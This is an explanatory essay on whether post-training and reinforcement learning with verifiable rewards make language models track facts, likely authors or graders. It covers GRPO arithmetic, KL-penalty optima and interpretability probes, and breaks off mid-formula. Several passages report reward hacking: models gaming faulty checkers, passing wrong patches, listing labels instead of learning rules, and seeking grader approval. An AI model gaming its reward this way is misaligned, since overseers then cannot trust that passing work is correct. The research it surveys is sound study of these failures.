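# Do post-training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards move language models toward modeling the world?

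## How language models are trained and what each stage rewards

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first fit the network to a very large body of text, most of it written by people, which yields a base model. All later training is called post-training. For some years, post-training relied mainly on human judgement of what a good answer looks like. Since 2024, developers have added more and more training that relies on automatic checks, such as whether code passes a test or a number matches an answer key. Researchers disagree about whether this newer feedback makes a model's outputs depend on how things actually are or mostly picks out one kind of author from the many that the base model could already imitate.

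Suppose a user asks a coding model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes what looks like a competent programmer's work, with a sensible name and a one-line description. The function sorts the list and returns the element in the middle position. Given 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3 and fails its test. The right answer is 2.5, because a list of even length has two middle values and the median is their average.

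Prediction training scores the model on how much probability it gave to text that somebody wrote, without running the function. People do make this slip, and if it is common in the training text, a model that gives it a high probability predicts well. A test-based reward gives the function 0, but it would give 1 to a clumsy version that returned 2.5, even if no experienced programmer would publish it. The two signals usually agree, since most published code works, but they differ where people commonly make mistakes.

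### Predicting text

The first stage minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T it is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token that the model thought had an even chance adds 0.69 to the sum; one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the average down. Over a whole corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which continuations occur. So if three authors in ten make the median slip in a given context, the best prediction puts 0.3 on the slip, and a model that put zero there would have an infinite loss. The people who wrote the corpus settle what counts as a good prediction, and they settled it before training began.

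Prediction takes up most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of training for a family of fully open models. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train, including about 47 days of prediction. It trained first on some 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering ("midtraining"), and then on long documents. The midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning. A modern base model has therefore already seen much of the behaviour that post-training rewards, which affects any comparison of models before and after post-training. Some developers also apply the same loss to execution traces, which record a program's variables as it runs.

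### Imitating chosen answers, then pleasing a judge

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer they want, and train the model on the pairs. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) explains that the recipe for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, counts only the assistant's tokens in the loss, so the model learns to predict the answer and not the question.

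Whoever chooses the example answers decides what counts as good at this stage, and a language model often writes them. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe for post-training, used about 939,000 prompts here. Some of the data came from expert workers and volunteers. For other parts, GPT-4o wrote mathematics solutions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs. A curator could run each program first and discard the failures, so that correctness affects which examples are kept. The loss still rewards closeness to the chosen text, token by token, so a correct median function that differs from the chosen one gets no credit for being correct.

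In preference training, a reviewer compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, on many such judgements, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second network and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Either way, the standard is a reviewer's opinion, or a network's estimate of it, and the reviewer may be another language model. A reviewer will reject the median function if they run it, but may well prefer it to the clumsy version that works if they only read it.

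### Rewards from a check

Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer and returns 10 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. For school mathematics, the function extracts the final number and compares it with the correct answer. For instructions such as how many paragraphs to write, it runs a small program written for that kind of constraint. For code, the check is usually a test suite (*DéjàQ*, 2026). According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), RLVR has a practical advantage over RLHF when every prompt has an unambiguous check, because developers then need no reward model, whose noise could swamp the training signal.

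So a program checks whether the output is good, but people wrote that program and compiled the answer key, and their checks can miss errors. For example, a test suite containing only odd-length lists will pass a median function that fails only on even-length lists.

Verma's practitioner book *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes fine-tuning as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and RLVR as teaching judgment. The dispute is largely over whether "judgment" is the right word for what RLVR produces. Real pipelines also don't always follow these three stages neatly. Ettinger and colleagues follow this order for their main reasoning model, but their reinforcement learning also covers general chat, where no program can check the answer, and they train a variant by applying RLVR directly to the base model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3,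 GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers also use on-policy distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores every token of it. The scores are based on the teacher's probabilities, not directly on the outcome.

### One update, with numbers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for RLVR. Lambert and colleagues used an older method, proximal policy optimization, which trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same problem.

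Take the median problem again. The current model writes eight functions, sampled at random so that they differ. The test runs each one; two pass and six fail. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, which gives

mean = 2/8 = 0.25

standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43

Each function then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

correct: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73

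wrong: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58

The trainer now adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens of the two correct functions more probable in their contexts, in proportion to 1.73, and the tokens of the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to 0.58. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability beyond a set ratio in one round. Then the model writes new answers and the cycle repeats. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per problem and one update per round of sampling.

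Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls the signal "terminal and scalar", meaning that it is a single number that arrives at the end. A pointless comment in a correct function gets the same +1.73 as the line that made it work. If all eight functions begin by sorting the list, the two updates at +1.73 and the six at −0.58 roughly cancel for that line. The net update reflects the differences between the functions that passed and those that failed, plus a fair amount of noise that averages out only over many problems and samples.

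The weights depend on how rare success is.

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A correct answer gets the most weight when it is the only correct one in its group. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards the whole update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct answers and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. That standard deviation is largest when half the answers are correct.

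When all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The problem then contributes nothing to the update, even if some attempts came closer than others. It also contributes nothing when all eight answers are correct, because every reward again equals the mean.

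Such groups are common on hard problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, Bay and Yearick put the chance that all G attempts in a group succeed or all fail at pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a problem the model solves one time in twenty, that chance is about 66% with eight attempts and about 4% with 64. Imitation does not have this limit, because a developer can show the model an answer it would never have written.

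Variants of GRPO mostly change the same quantities. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, that division inflates the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler related method, trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that this method discards incorrect answers, whereas GRPO lowers their probability.

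### The penalty for drifting

Many recipes also charge the model for moving away from where it started. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy of the starting model. The objective is then to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over answers that the trained model writes, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price. Lambert and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their final 8-billion-parameter model, so an answer whose probability had grown tenfold would incur a charge of about 0.12, against a reward of 10 for being correct.

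Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, explain that the penalty is usually included to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task, and to keep the language fluent. It also ties the trained model to the text-generating process behind the base model, and the best possible model under this objective can be written as a simple formula in terms of the starting model. The penalty is optional, however. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to leave more room for exploration, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trains with no reference model at all. An argument that relies on the penalty therefore applies only to training runs that use it.

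### Measuring what training changed

The simplest measure, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves on a single attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@8. A model that solves every problem half the time also scores 50% on pass@1, but it scores 99.6% on pass@8. Pass@k with a large k therefore roughly measures what a model can produce at all, while pass@1 measures what it produces reliably.

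Researchers can also examine the network's internals. Suppose a researcher wants to know if a coding model's activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) encode whether a list has even length. The researcher records the activations on many programs, labels each program by whether its list has odd or even length, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy on new programs shows that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to alter the activations and see if the output changes.

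Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to choose in advance which concept to look for. It is a small additional network that learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space and reconstructs each activation from only a few of them. The dictionary has to be large because, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes, models represent many concepts in a limited number of dimensions. Researchers call a direction a feature when it corresponds to a recognisable concept. They usually name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, so the label is an interpretation.

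A crosscoder extends the method to several models, such as a base model and its post-trained version. It learns one dictionary of features for all of them, with a separate decoder for each model that turns the features back into that model's activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* compares the length of a feature's direction in the two decoders. Equal lengths mean that the models share the feature, and a length near zero in one decoder means that the feature belongs to the other model. Yu and colleagues point out that the standard crosscoder computes a single activation per feature for all the models together, so it cannot show when post-training has made a model use a shared feature more often or in different places.

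## What it means for an output to track the world, an author or a grader

Suppose the coding model writes a median function that returns 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The output could depend on any of three facts: 2.5 is the median, a careful programmer would write a function that returns it, or the unit test accepts it. When all three are true, we can't tell from the output alone which one it depends on.

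Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite two networks that looked competent on their training data but had learned to depend on the wrong thing. One was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. The other diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

### Changing one thing at a time

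Let w be the fact of the matter, b the answer that the text's likely author would give, and r the answer that the grader (whatever assigns the reward) would accept. An output tracks one of these if it would change when that one changed and the other two stayed fixed. It can track more than one.

"The rest" has to mean the competing explanations, not the route by which the fact reaches the model. A fact reaches a model only through its training or its prompt, and if both were also held fixed, the output could not change. When the fact is in the prompt, as the body of a function is, a researcher can edit the body and look at the next answer. When the model learned the fact in training, the researcher compares copies of the model trained on different evidence.

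Højmark and colleagues apply this kind of test to the grader. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended task whenever the grader rewards that task, so ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish them. The researchers therefore fine-tune two copies of one model on matched sets of invented documents. In one set the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and in the other set the preferences are swapped. Both copies then get the same task, and the gap between their behaviours measures how much the grader matters. The researchers teach the preferences through fine-tuning because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt or recognise the prompt as a test.

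Højmark and colleagues' definition separates what shaped a model from what its outputs depend on now. Every model trained with RLVR was shaped partly by its grader, but a model can reliably earn reward without representing the reward process, and then its outputs do not track the grader in this sense. They also treat tracking as relative to a range of inputs. The same model might track users' satisfaction in casual chat and reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training.

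### Why a good predictor needs a model of the world

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that although a base model learns from text alone, it has to model much more than authors to predict them well. They borrow an example from earlier work on extracting what a network has learned, in which a network predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera, the correct prediction is an image of the diamond still in the vault. To get this right in general, the network has to model both the vault and the camera, and only part of what it models about the vault shows up in its prediction.

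For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data: people write about some of what happens, and developers collect, filter and tokenise what they wrote. Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a strong network would model only the writers, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. A bug report, for instance, is hard to predict without some idea of what the program did. They expect the network's model of the world to be more detailed near the people who write and less detailed further away, because each further detail improves token prediction less.

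This is an argument that the network contains a model of the world. It gives no reason to expect true outputs, because people's mistakes are part of the process that turns the world into text, and a pure predictor predicts well by reproducing them. A predictor that represents medians perfectly should still make the median error as often as programmers do. It may even use what it represents about medians to work out which lists will expose the error.

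Prompting does not remove the difficulty. If a user adds a sentence stating that an expert has checked the answer, the model will predict the kind of text that follows such a sentence. The added sentence is only another observation, and some texts that claim expert approval are wrong. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that a prompt can condition a predictor on what it would observe through its "camera", but never directly on the facts.

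The argument concerns models that predict well enough to match people on other cognitive tasks, and how far it applies to a particular base model is an empirical question. A weaker model could rely on a loose collection of heuristics, and so could a strong model on an obscure topic.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes the same situation in different terms. It compares the trained network to a law of physics and calls it a simulator, and it calls the characters and processes in the network's text simulacra. The simulator is trained for realism, which includes predicting the mistakes people are likely to make. But some tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, depend little on anyone's opinion, and training to predict them favors a better model of the world.

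Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. A base model playing a knowledgeable assistant will answer "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France, because that is what such a character would say. If developers froze the model's weights before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and the model has no web access and no way to learn the date, it may name France, the 2018 winner, as the reigning champion, just as a well-informed person would have in 2018.

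They sort a chatbot's false statements into three kinds and propose telling them apart by asking the same question repeatedly. Invented answers vary widely from sample to sample, while an error that the weights encode as fact barely changes. A deceptive character may also repeat itself, but its story should change depending on what each listener already knows. The popular median slip is a fourth kind, in which the weights encode the right answer but the character gives a wrong one without intending to deceive. Resampling would not reveal this, because a stable mistake looks the same whether or not the network also encodes the truth.

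Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models. They say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the account, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down.

### Having a world model and using it

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that "world model" has no agreed definition. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) starts from a standard formalism consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change states, and a distribution over starting states. If the states are token sequences and the only action is to append a token, every language model fits, but the "world" is the text itself. The formalism doesn't require the model to represent what a function returns when somebody runs it, so a useful definition has to say which world the model represents.

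Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, do say. Let s be a state of the world, α(s) the input that the network receives when the world is in that state, f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations, and g a simple probe. The network contains a world model if

g(f₁(α(s))) = φ(s)

where φ(s) is a simplified description of the state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board. In other words, reading the activations gives the same description as looking at the world. In practice the match is only approximate.

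They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. An equally simple probe must not be able to read the description directly from the input or the output. For example, counts of which words occur together already contain rough geographic information, so a linear map of the world's cities inside a language model may be inherited from the data rather than computed by the network. Accurate answers are also not enough, since a large enough lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without modelling the game.

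Even a world model that meets these conditions might not affect the outputs, because the later layers could use only a part of the activations that does not contain it. A probe would still succeed, so researchers also have to alter the activations to test whether the outputs depend on what the probe found. Li and colleagues illustrate such a test with a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the review. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text.

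By this standard, the network contains and uses a world model, but the neuron represents only the reviewer's state of mind. The neuron could work perfectly while the network praised a kettle that leaks. So evidence that a network uses a world model is not enough to show that its statements track the facts they are about.

In reinforcement learning, "world model" has usually meant a model that predicts the effects of actions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, made this usage prominent by training a large network to model a game environment and a small controller to act with its help. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in a survey also called *World Models*, define this narrow sense as a learned function from a state and an action to the next state, plus a predictor of reward. They contrast it with a looser sense that covers any general-purpose simulator. For text, Li, Wang and colleagues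 (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, require the model to take a state and a candidate action and describe the state that would follow, such as the page that a click would open. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets a stricter condition on the network's internal computation, which counts only if it carries information about the consequences of actions on an external environment.

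*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) defines a world model as an internal state that approximates the hidden state and dynamics of the process that generated the data. The network must also use this internal state, meaning that its predictions are a simple function of it. The process is the game itself when the data are records of a board game, but for ordinary prose it includes the people writing, so a model of authors can also count as a world model under this definition.

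From here on, a world model means an internal representation of a situation's state and of how actions or events change it, which the language model uses to produce its outputs. This definition is stricter than Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's, which deliberately leaves out the effects of actions and treats whether the model uses the representation as a separate question. Events include changes that no agent makes, such as a line of code changing a variable. A successful probe or a correct prediction of what a click will do is evidence for part of a world model, but neither is enough to establish one. A model can meet this definition and still produce outputs that track an author. For example, it might use an accurate simulation of a program to predict how a beginner will misread the code.

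### Hard cases

The three candidates come apart in different ways.

| Case | Fact (w) | Likely author (b) | Grader (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? (casual forum, sound key) | no | yes | no |
| What does a function named "median" return for 1, 2, 3, 10, if its code computes the mean? (hasty reader, sound key) | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| What is the median of 1, 2, 3, 4? (careful author, faulty key) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
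| The same question (careful author, sound key) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A researcher can't change whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon to see if the model's answer changes, but can approximate that test by collecting popular beliefs, some true and some false, that people repeat equally often. If the model affirms the true and false beliefs at the same rate, its answers follow popularity. The author is easier to vary. If the model answers "yes" in a forum thread and "no" in an astronaut's memoir, its answer depends on the author. But the same model may well track the fact when a user asks it directly.

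The misnamed function allows a cleaner experiment because both the name and the code are in the prompt, so a researcher can change one while keeping the other fixed. An answer that depends on what the program does will change only when the code changes, while one that depends on what people usually mean by "median" will change with the name. However, a careful programmer would also read the code and answer 4. The experiment can therefore distinguish tracking the facts from imitating a hasty author, but not from imitating a careful one.

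What a model learns from a faulty answer key depends largely on how regular the errors are. A single wrong entry among thousands has little effect beyond that entry. If the key gives the upper of the two middle values as the median of every even-length list, the model may learn to return that value. Its outputs would then not track the median. They would not track the grader either, in Højmark and colleagues' sense, because they would stay the same even if the model were persuaded that somebody had corrected the key. The reward cannot show whether the model learned this rule or learned to track the grader. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of rewarding a model for images that people rate as beautiful. The model could earn the same reward by learning beauty, the raters' particular taste, or how to imitate somebody eager for the raters' approval.

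A model that tracks the facts is hardest to distinguish from one that tracks an author when the author is an expert. If the expert is right on 99 questions in 100, the two models can differ on only one of them, so their average scores will be nearly the same. The useful test questions are the ones experts got wrong. In 1980, for example, a well-trained doctor would probably have blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but the main cause was a bacterium.

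Questions that no expert has yet answered can test the author hypothesis only if the imagined author has limits. A simulated expert who runs an unfamiliar program will report whatever the program returns, so predicting that report requires working out the true result. If the author may be right about everything, tracking an expert is no different from tracking the world. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a predictor of people may predict someone more capable than anyone in its training data, but cannot go beyond what any conceivable person could write. A narrower limit, such as the beliefs of actual specialists, makes for sharper tests.

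### Three copies of one model

Suppose developers train three copies of a base model on the same several thousand questions about science, everyday facts and short programs. Copy A gets RLVR with a correct answer key, compiled by measuring things and running code. Copy B also gets RLVR, but its key has the popular wrong answer wherever there is one. Copy C learns by imitating answers written by experts. The developers then test all three on new questions, including some on topics the training didn't cover.

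If outcome feedback makes outputs track the world, A should give the measured answer on at least some questions where experts are wrong and C repeats their error, including questions about facts of the same kind that weren't in A's key. B should learn popular mistakes, because popular opinion determined its rewards. But where there is no popular opinion, as with the output of an unfamiliar program, B's key was correct, so B should improve there much as A does.

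If training mostly selects an author, the pattern should be different. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" For A and C the answer is a well-informed specialist, so the two copies should resemble each other and share specialists' blind spots. For B it is somebody who believes what most people believe, so B should pick up misconceptions that never appeared in its key, and perhaps a layperson's manner. The correct program answers in B's key complicate this prediction, because few people who hold every common misconception can also trace code reliably. B would then settle on an unusual character who does both, or on one who tells people what they expect to hear.

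If outputs track the grader, A and B would be the same kind of system with different answer keys. One can test this by giving each system documents that describe a changed grader, as Højmark and colleagues do. A should start making popular mistakes if the grader is now described as rewarding them, and B should start giving correct answers if it is described as rewarding those. C never received a reward, so the documents should change its answers less. If outputs instead track the world or an author, A should mostly keep its answers as long as the documents change only what the grader rewards, not the facts.

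The developers could also probe B's activations. If the probe found the correct answer while B wrote the popular one, that would be consistent with all three views, since the base model may have encoded the correct answer before the copies were made. The developers would learn more by altering the encoded answer in both A and B and comparing the results. If A's answers changed and B's did not, both copies would contain the same knowledge, but only A would be using it to answer.

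## The argument that outcome feedback pulls outputs toward the truth

The argument that outcome feedback like copy A's pulls a model's outputs toward the truth has five premises:

1. Facts settle whether an output passes the check, whatever authors tend to write.
2. Training raises the probability of outputs that pass.
3. Where typical text and the truth diverge, training therefore favors the truth.
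4. The cheapest general way to pass is to represent the relevant facts.
5. What the model learns carries over to questions that nobody checks.

Premises 1 to 3, if true, establish only that the model answers its training questions correctly, which a large enough lookup table could also do. Premises 4 and 5 are needed to conclude that training produces a world model and truthful answers in general.

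### Who or what settles the check

A test of a median function gives the same result no matter how many programmers have published code with the same mistake. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds that compilers, proof assistants and simulators don't depend on the model's internal state, so they check a strong model's output as reliably as a weak one's.

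However, the people who write tests and answer keys make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the resulting errors. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, a persistent attacker found, for 28.5% of sampled tasks, a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Even Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may be a mistranslation of the original problem.

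Training can still favor correct answers when the checker makes many errors. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) summarize a checker by J, the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A checker that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. Their analysis of GRPO predicts that correct answers come to dominate whenever J is above zero, and wrong answers whenever it is below zero. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, and the direction of learning did reverse at zero. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards.

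This tolerance applies to random errors. If a model can learn to trigger an error, even a rare one can ruin training. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker.

The worrying errors for the dispute about truth and authorship are those that the makers of the answer key share with everyone else, as in copy B's key. So the premise is secure where a machine runs the code or an instrument takes the measurement, but much weaker where the key records what people believe.

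### What happens to the probabilities

The objective with a drift penalty has an exact solution. For one prompt, we want the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over all possible answers y and the probabilities must add up to 1. Write λ for the multiplier that enforces this constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

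r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β − λ = 0

The terms β and λ are the same for every answer, so they only affect the overall scale. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. In words, the new probability is proportional to the base probability times exp(reward/β).

A base model might answer a question correctly 5% of the time, give a popular wrong answer 60% of the time and give other wrong answers 35% of the time. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.5, the right answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(2) ≈ 7.39, from 0.05 to 0.369. The wrong answers keep their combined weight of 0.95, because exp(0) = 1. The right answer's new probability is 0.369 / (0.369 + 0.95), or about 28%. With β = 0.2, the factor is exp(5) ≈ 148, and the right answer's probability rises to about 89%.

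| Answer | Base model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5% | 28.0% | 88.7% |
| Popular mistake | 60% | 45.5% | 7.2% |
| Other errors | 35% | 26.5% | 4.2% |

The ratio of the popular mistake to other errors is 60 to 35 in every column. The trained model errs less often, but the popular mistake makes up the same share of its errors as before training.

Both sides of the dispute can use this formula. Those who think that outcome feedback teaches truth can point out that the factor of 148 depends only on whether the answer is correct, and that it made the right answer more likely than the popular mistake even though the base model gave the mistake twelve times as much probability. Those who think that training selects an author can point to the rest of the formula. If the base model words the right answer like a textbook four times out of five and like a forum post otherwise,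 the trained model will keep that proportion, because the reward does not distinguish the two.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the standard reading of the formula, in which the pretrained model is the prior and the reward is the evidence that updates it. This evidence need not be about the world. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that preference training has the same optimum. A reviewer who likes the popular mistake would therefore multiply its probability by the same factor. So the formula moves outputs toward the truth only to the extent that the check rewards true outputs.

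If the checker has J = 0.7 and its errors are random, the expected rewards of right and wrong answers differ by 0.7 instead of 1. With β = 0.2, the factor drops from 148 to about 33, and the right answer ends at about 64% instead of 89%. This fits Gupta and Joshi's observation that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when there is a drift penalty.

Real training does not reach this optimum exactly. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β approaches zero, the formula's solution approaches the base model conditioned on passing, where all wrong answers disappear and the passing answers keep their relative probabilities. But a real network usually cannot represent that distribution perfectly, and the objective then gives more weight to a higher pass rate than to keeping those relative probabilities. Dymetman compares two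 imperfect candidates in a toy example with three valid outputs. One passes 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right proportions among the valid outputs. The other passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. For small enough β, the second candidate scores higher on the objective. Training with a small β may therefore discard some of what a model would inherit under the formula, including correct answers that the base model gave less often.

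A more basic objection to premise 2 is that training can reinforce only what the model writes. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero, whatever factor multiplies it. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it 3.5% of the time did so 99.9% of the time after training, while one that never produced it in 10,000 samples still never produced it after training. Partial credit can help with rare answers. On a competition mathematics problem, a pass-or-fail reward raised a model's success rate from 4% to 10%, whereas credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. But somebody had to know the solution to decide which steps deserved credit. For a question that nobody can yet answer, a check of the final answer may be the only reward available, and the model must then produce the right answer by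 chance before training can reinforce it.

### When the favorite answer is wrong

If a model becomes more accurate under RLVR, checking its answers against a true key may not be the cause. Training might only have made the model give the answers it already favored more often, and most of those were right. Some models improve at mathematics even with random rewards, so a rise in accuracy is weak evidence on its own that outcome feedback pulls outputs toward the truth.

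He and colleagues examined a reward that uses no outside facts. The model receives it when its answer matches its own most frequent answer. The same formula applies, but in the worked example the factor of 148 now multiplies the weight of the popular mistake. With β = 0.2, the mistake rises from 60% to 99.6% and the right answer falls from 5% to below 0.1%. The same reward helps when the model's most frequent answer is right.

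They trained one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter base model this way on mathematics problems and another with the correct answer key. At first the self-rewarded copy did at least as well as the other. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and even under the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) made a similar comparison and added a third run that masked the questions where the model's majority answer was wrong. That run stayed stable, which suggests that the wrong answers caused the collapse. The early gains in such experiments are weak evidence that feedback pulls outputs toward the truth, because a model can make them without a correct key. The later gap is better evidence that a correct key contributes something.

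Factual recall offers a more direct test. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer short factual questions without writing any reasoning, and rewarded only correctness. They removed every test question that shared a fact with the training set. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%. Taking a majority vote over 32 answers from the original model barely helped, so the gain cannot have come mainly from giving its most common answer more consistently. Training also made the model more likely to give right answers that it had previously given less often than wrong ones. On questions that the original model answered wrongly by default but correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, the trained model was right about 52% of the time.

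This is what premise 3 predicts, but there are two reservations. First, a model's most common wrong answer need not be a popular human mistake, so the experiment does not isolate cases where most authors are wrong. Second, the advantage over imitation may come from the form of the feedback rather than its accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning left the same Llama model at 29%, and training it on its own correct answers brought it to 37%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to two features of reinforcement learning: the model trains on its own answers, and it learns from the wrong ones as well as the right ones. Reinforcement learning would have both features even if the answer key were full of popular mistakes.

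### The cheapest way to pass

A model that works out what each line of a program does to the variables can use that one procedure to predict the outputs of ten thousand programs and of new ones. If it only memorizes those ten thousand outputs, it will fail on the next program. The argument is that if the training questions are varied enough, gradient descent will find the general procedure before it finds ten thousand special cases.

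However, training stops correcting the model once its answers pass, so a shortcut that works on the training distribution is enough. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark that asks models to infer a logical rule from examples but checks only the labels that the rule assigns. Models trained with RLVR listed the labels instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Defenders of premise 4 can reply that this checker was badly designed and that a test on new examples would have caught the shortcut. But the premise then depends on how well the checker catches shortcuts.

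One place to look for a general procedure is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, published in April, tested whether RLVR makes models depend on that reasoning. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after k tokens and makes the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer at that point, and p_T its probability after all T tokens, then

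CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS( p_k , p_T )

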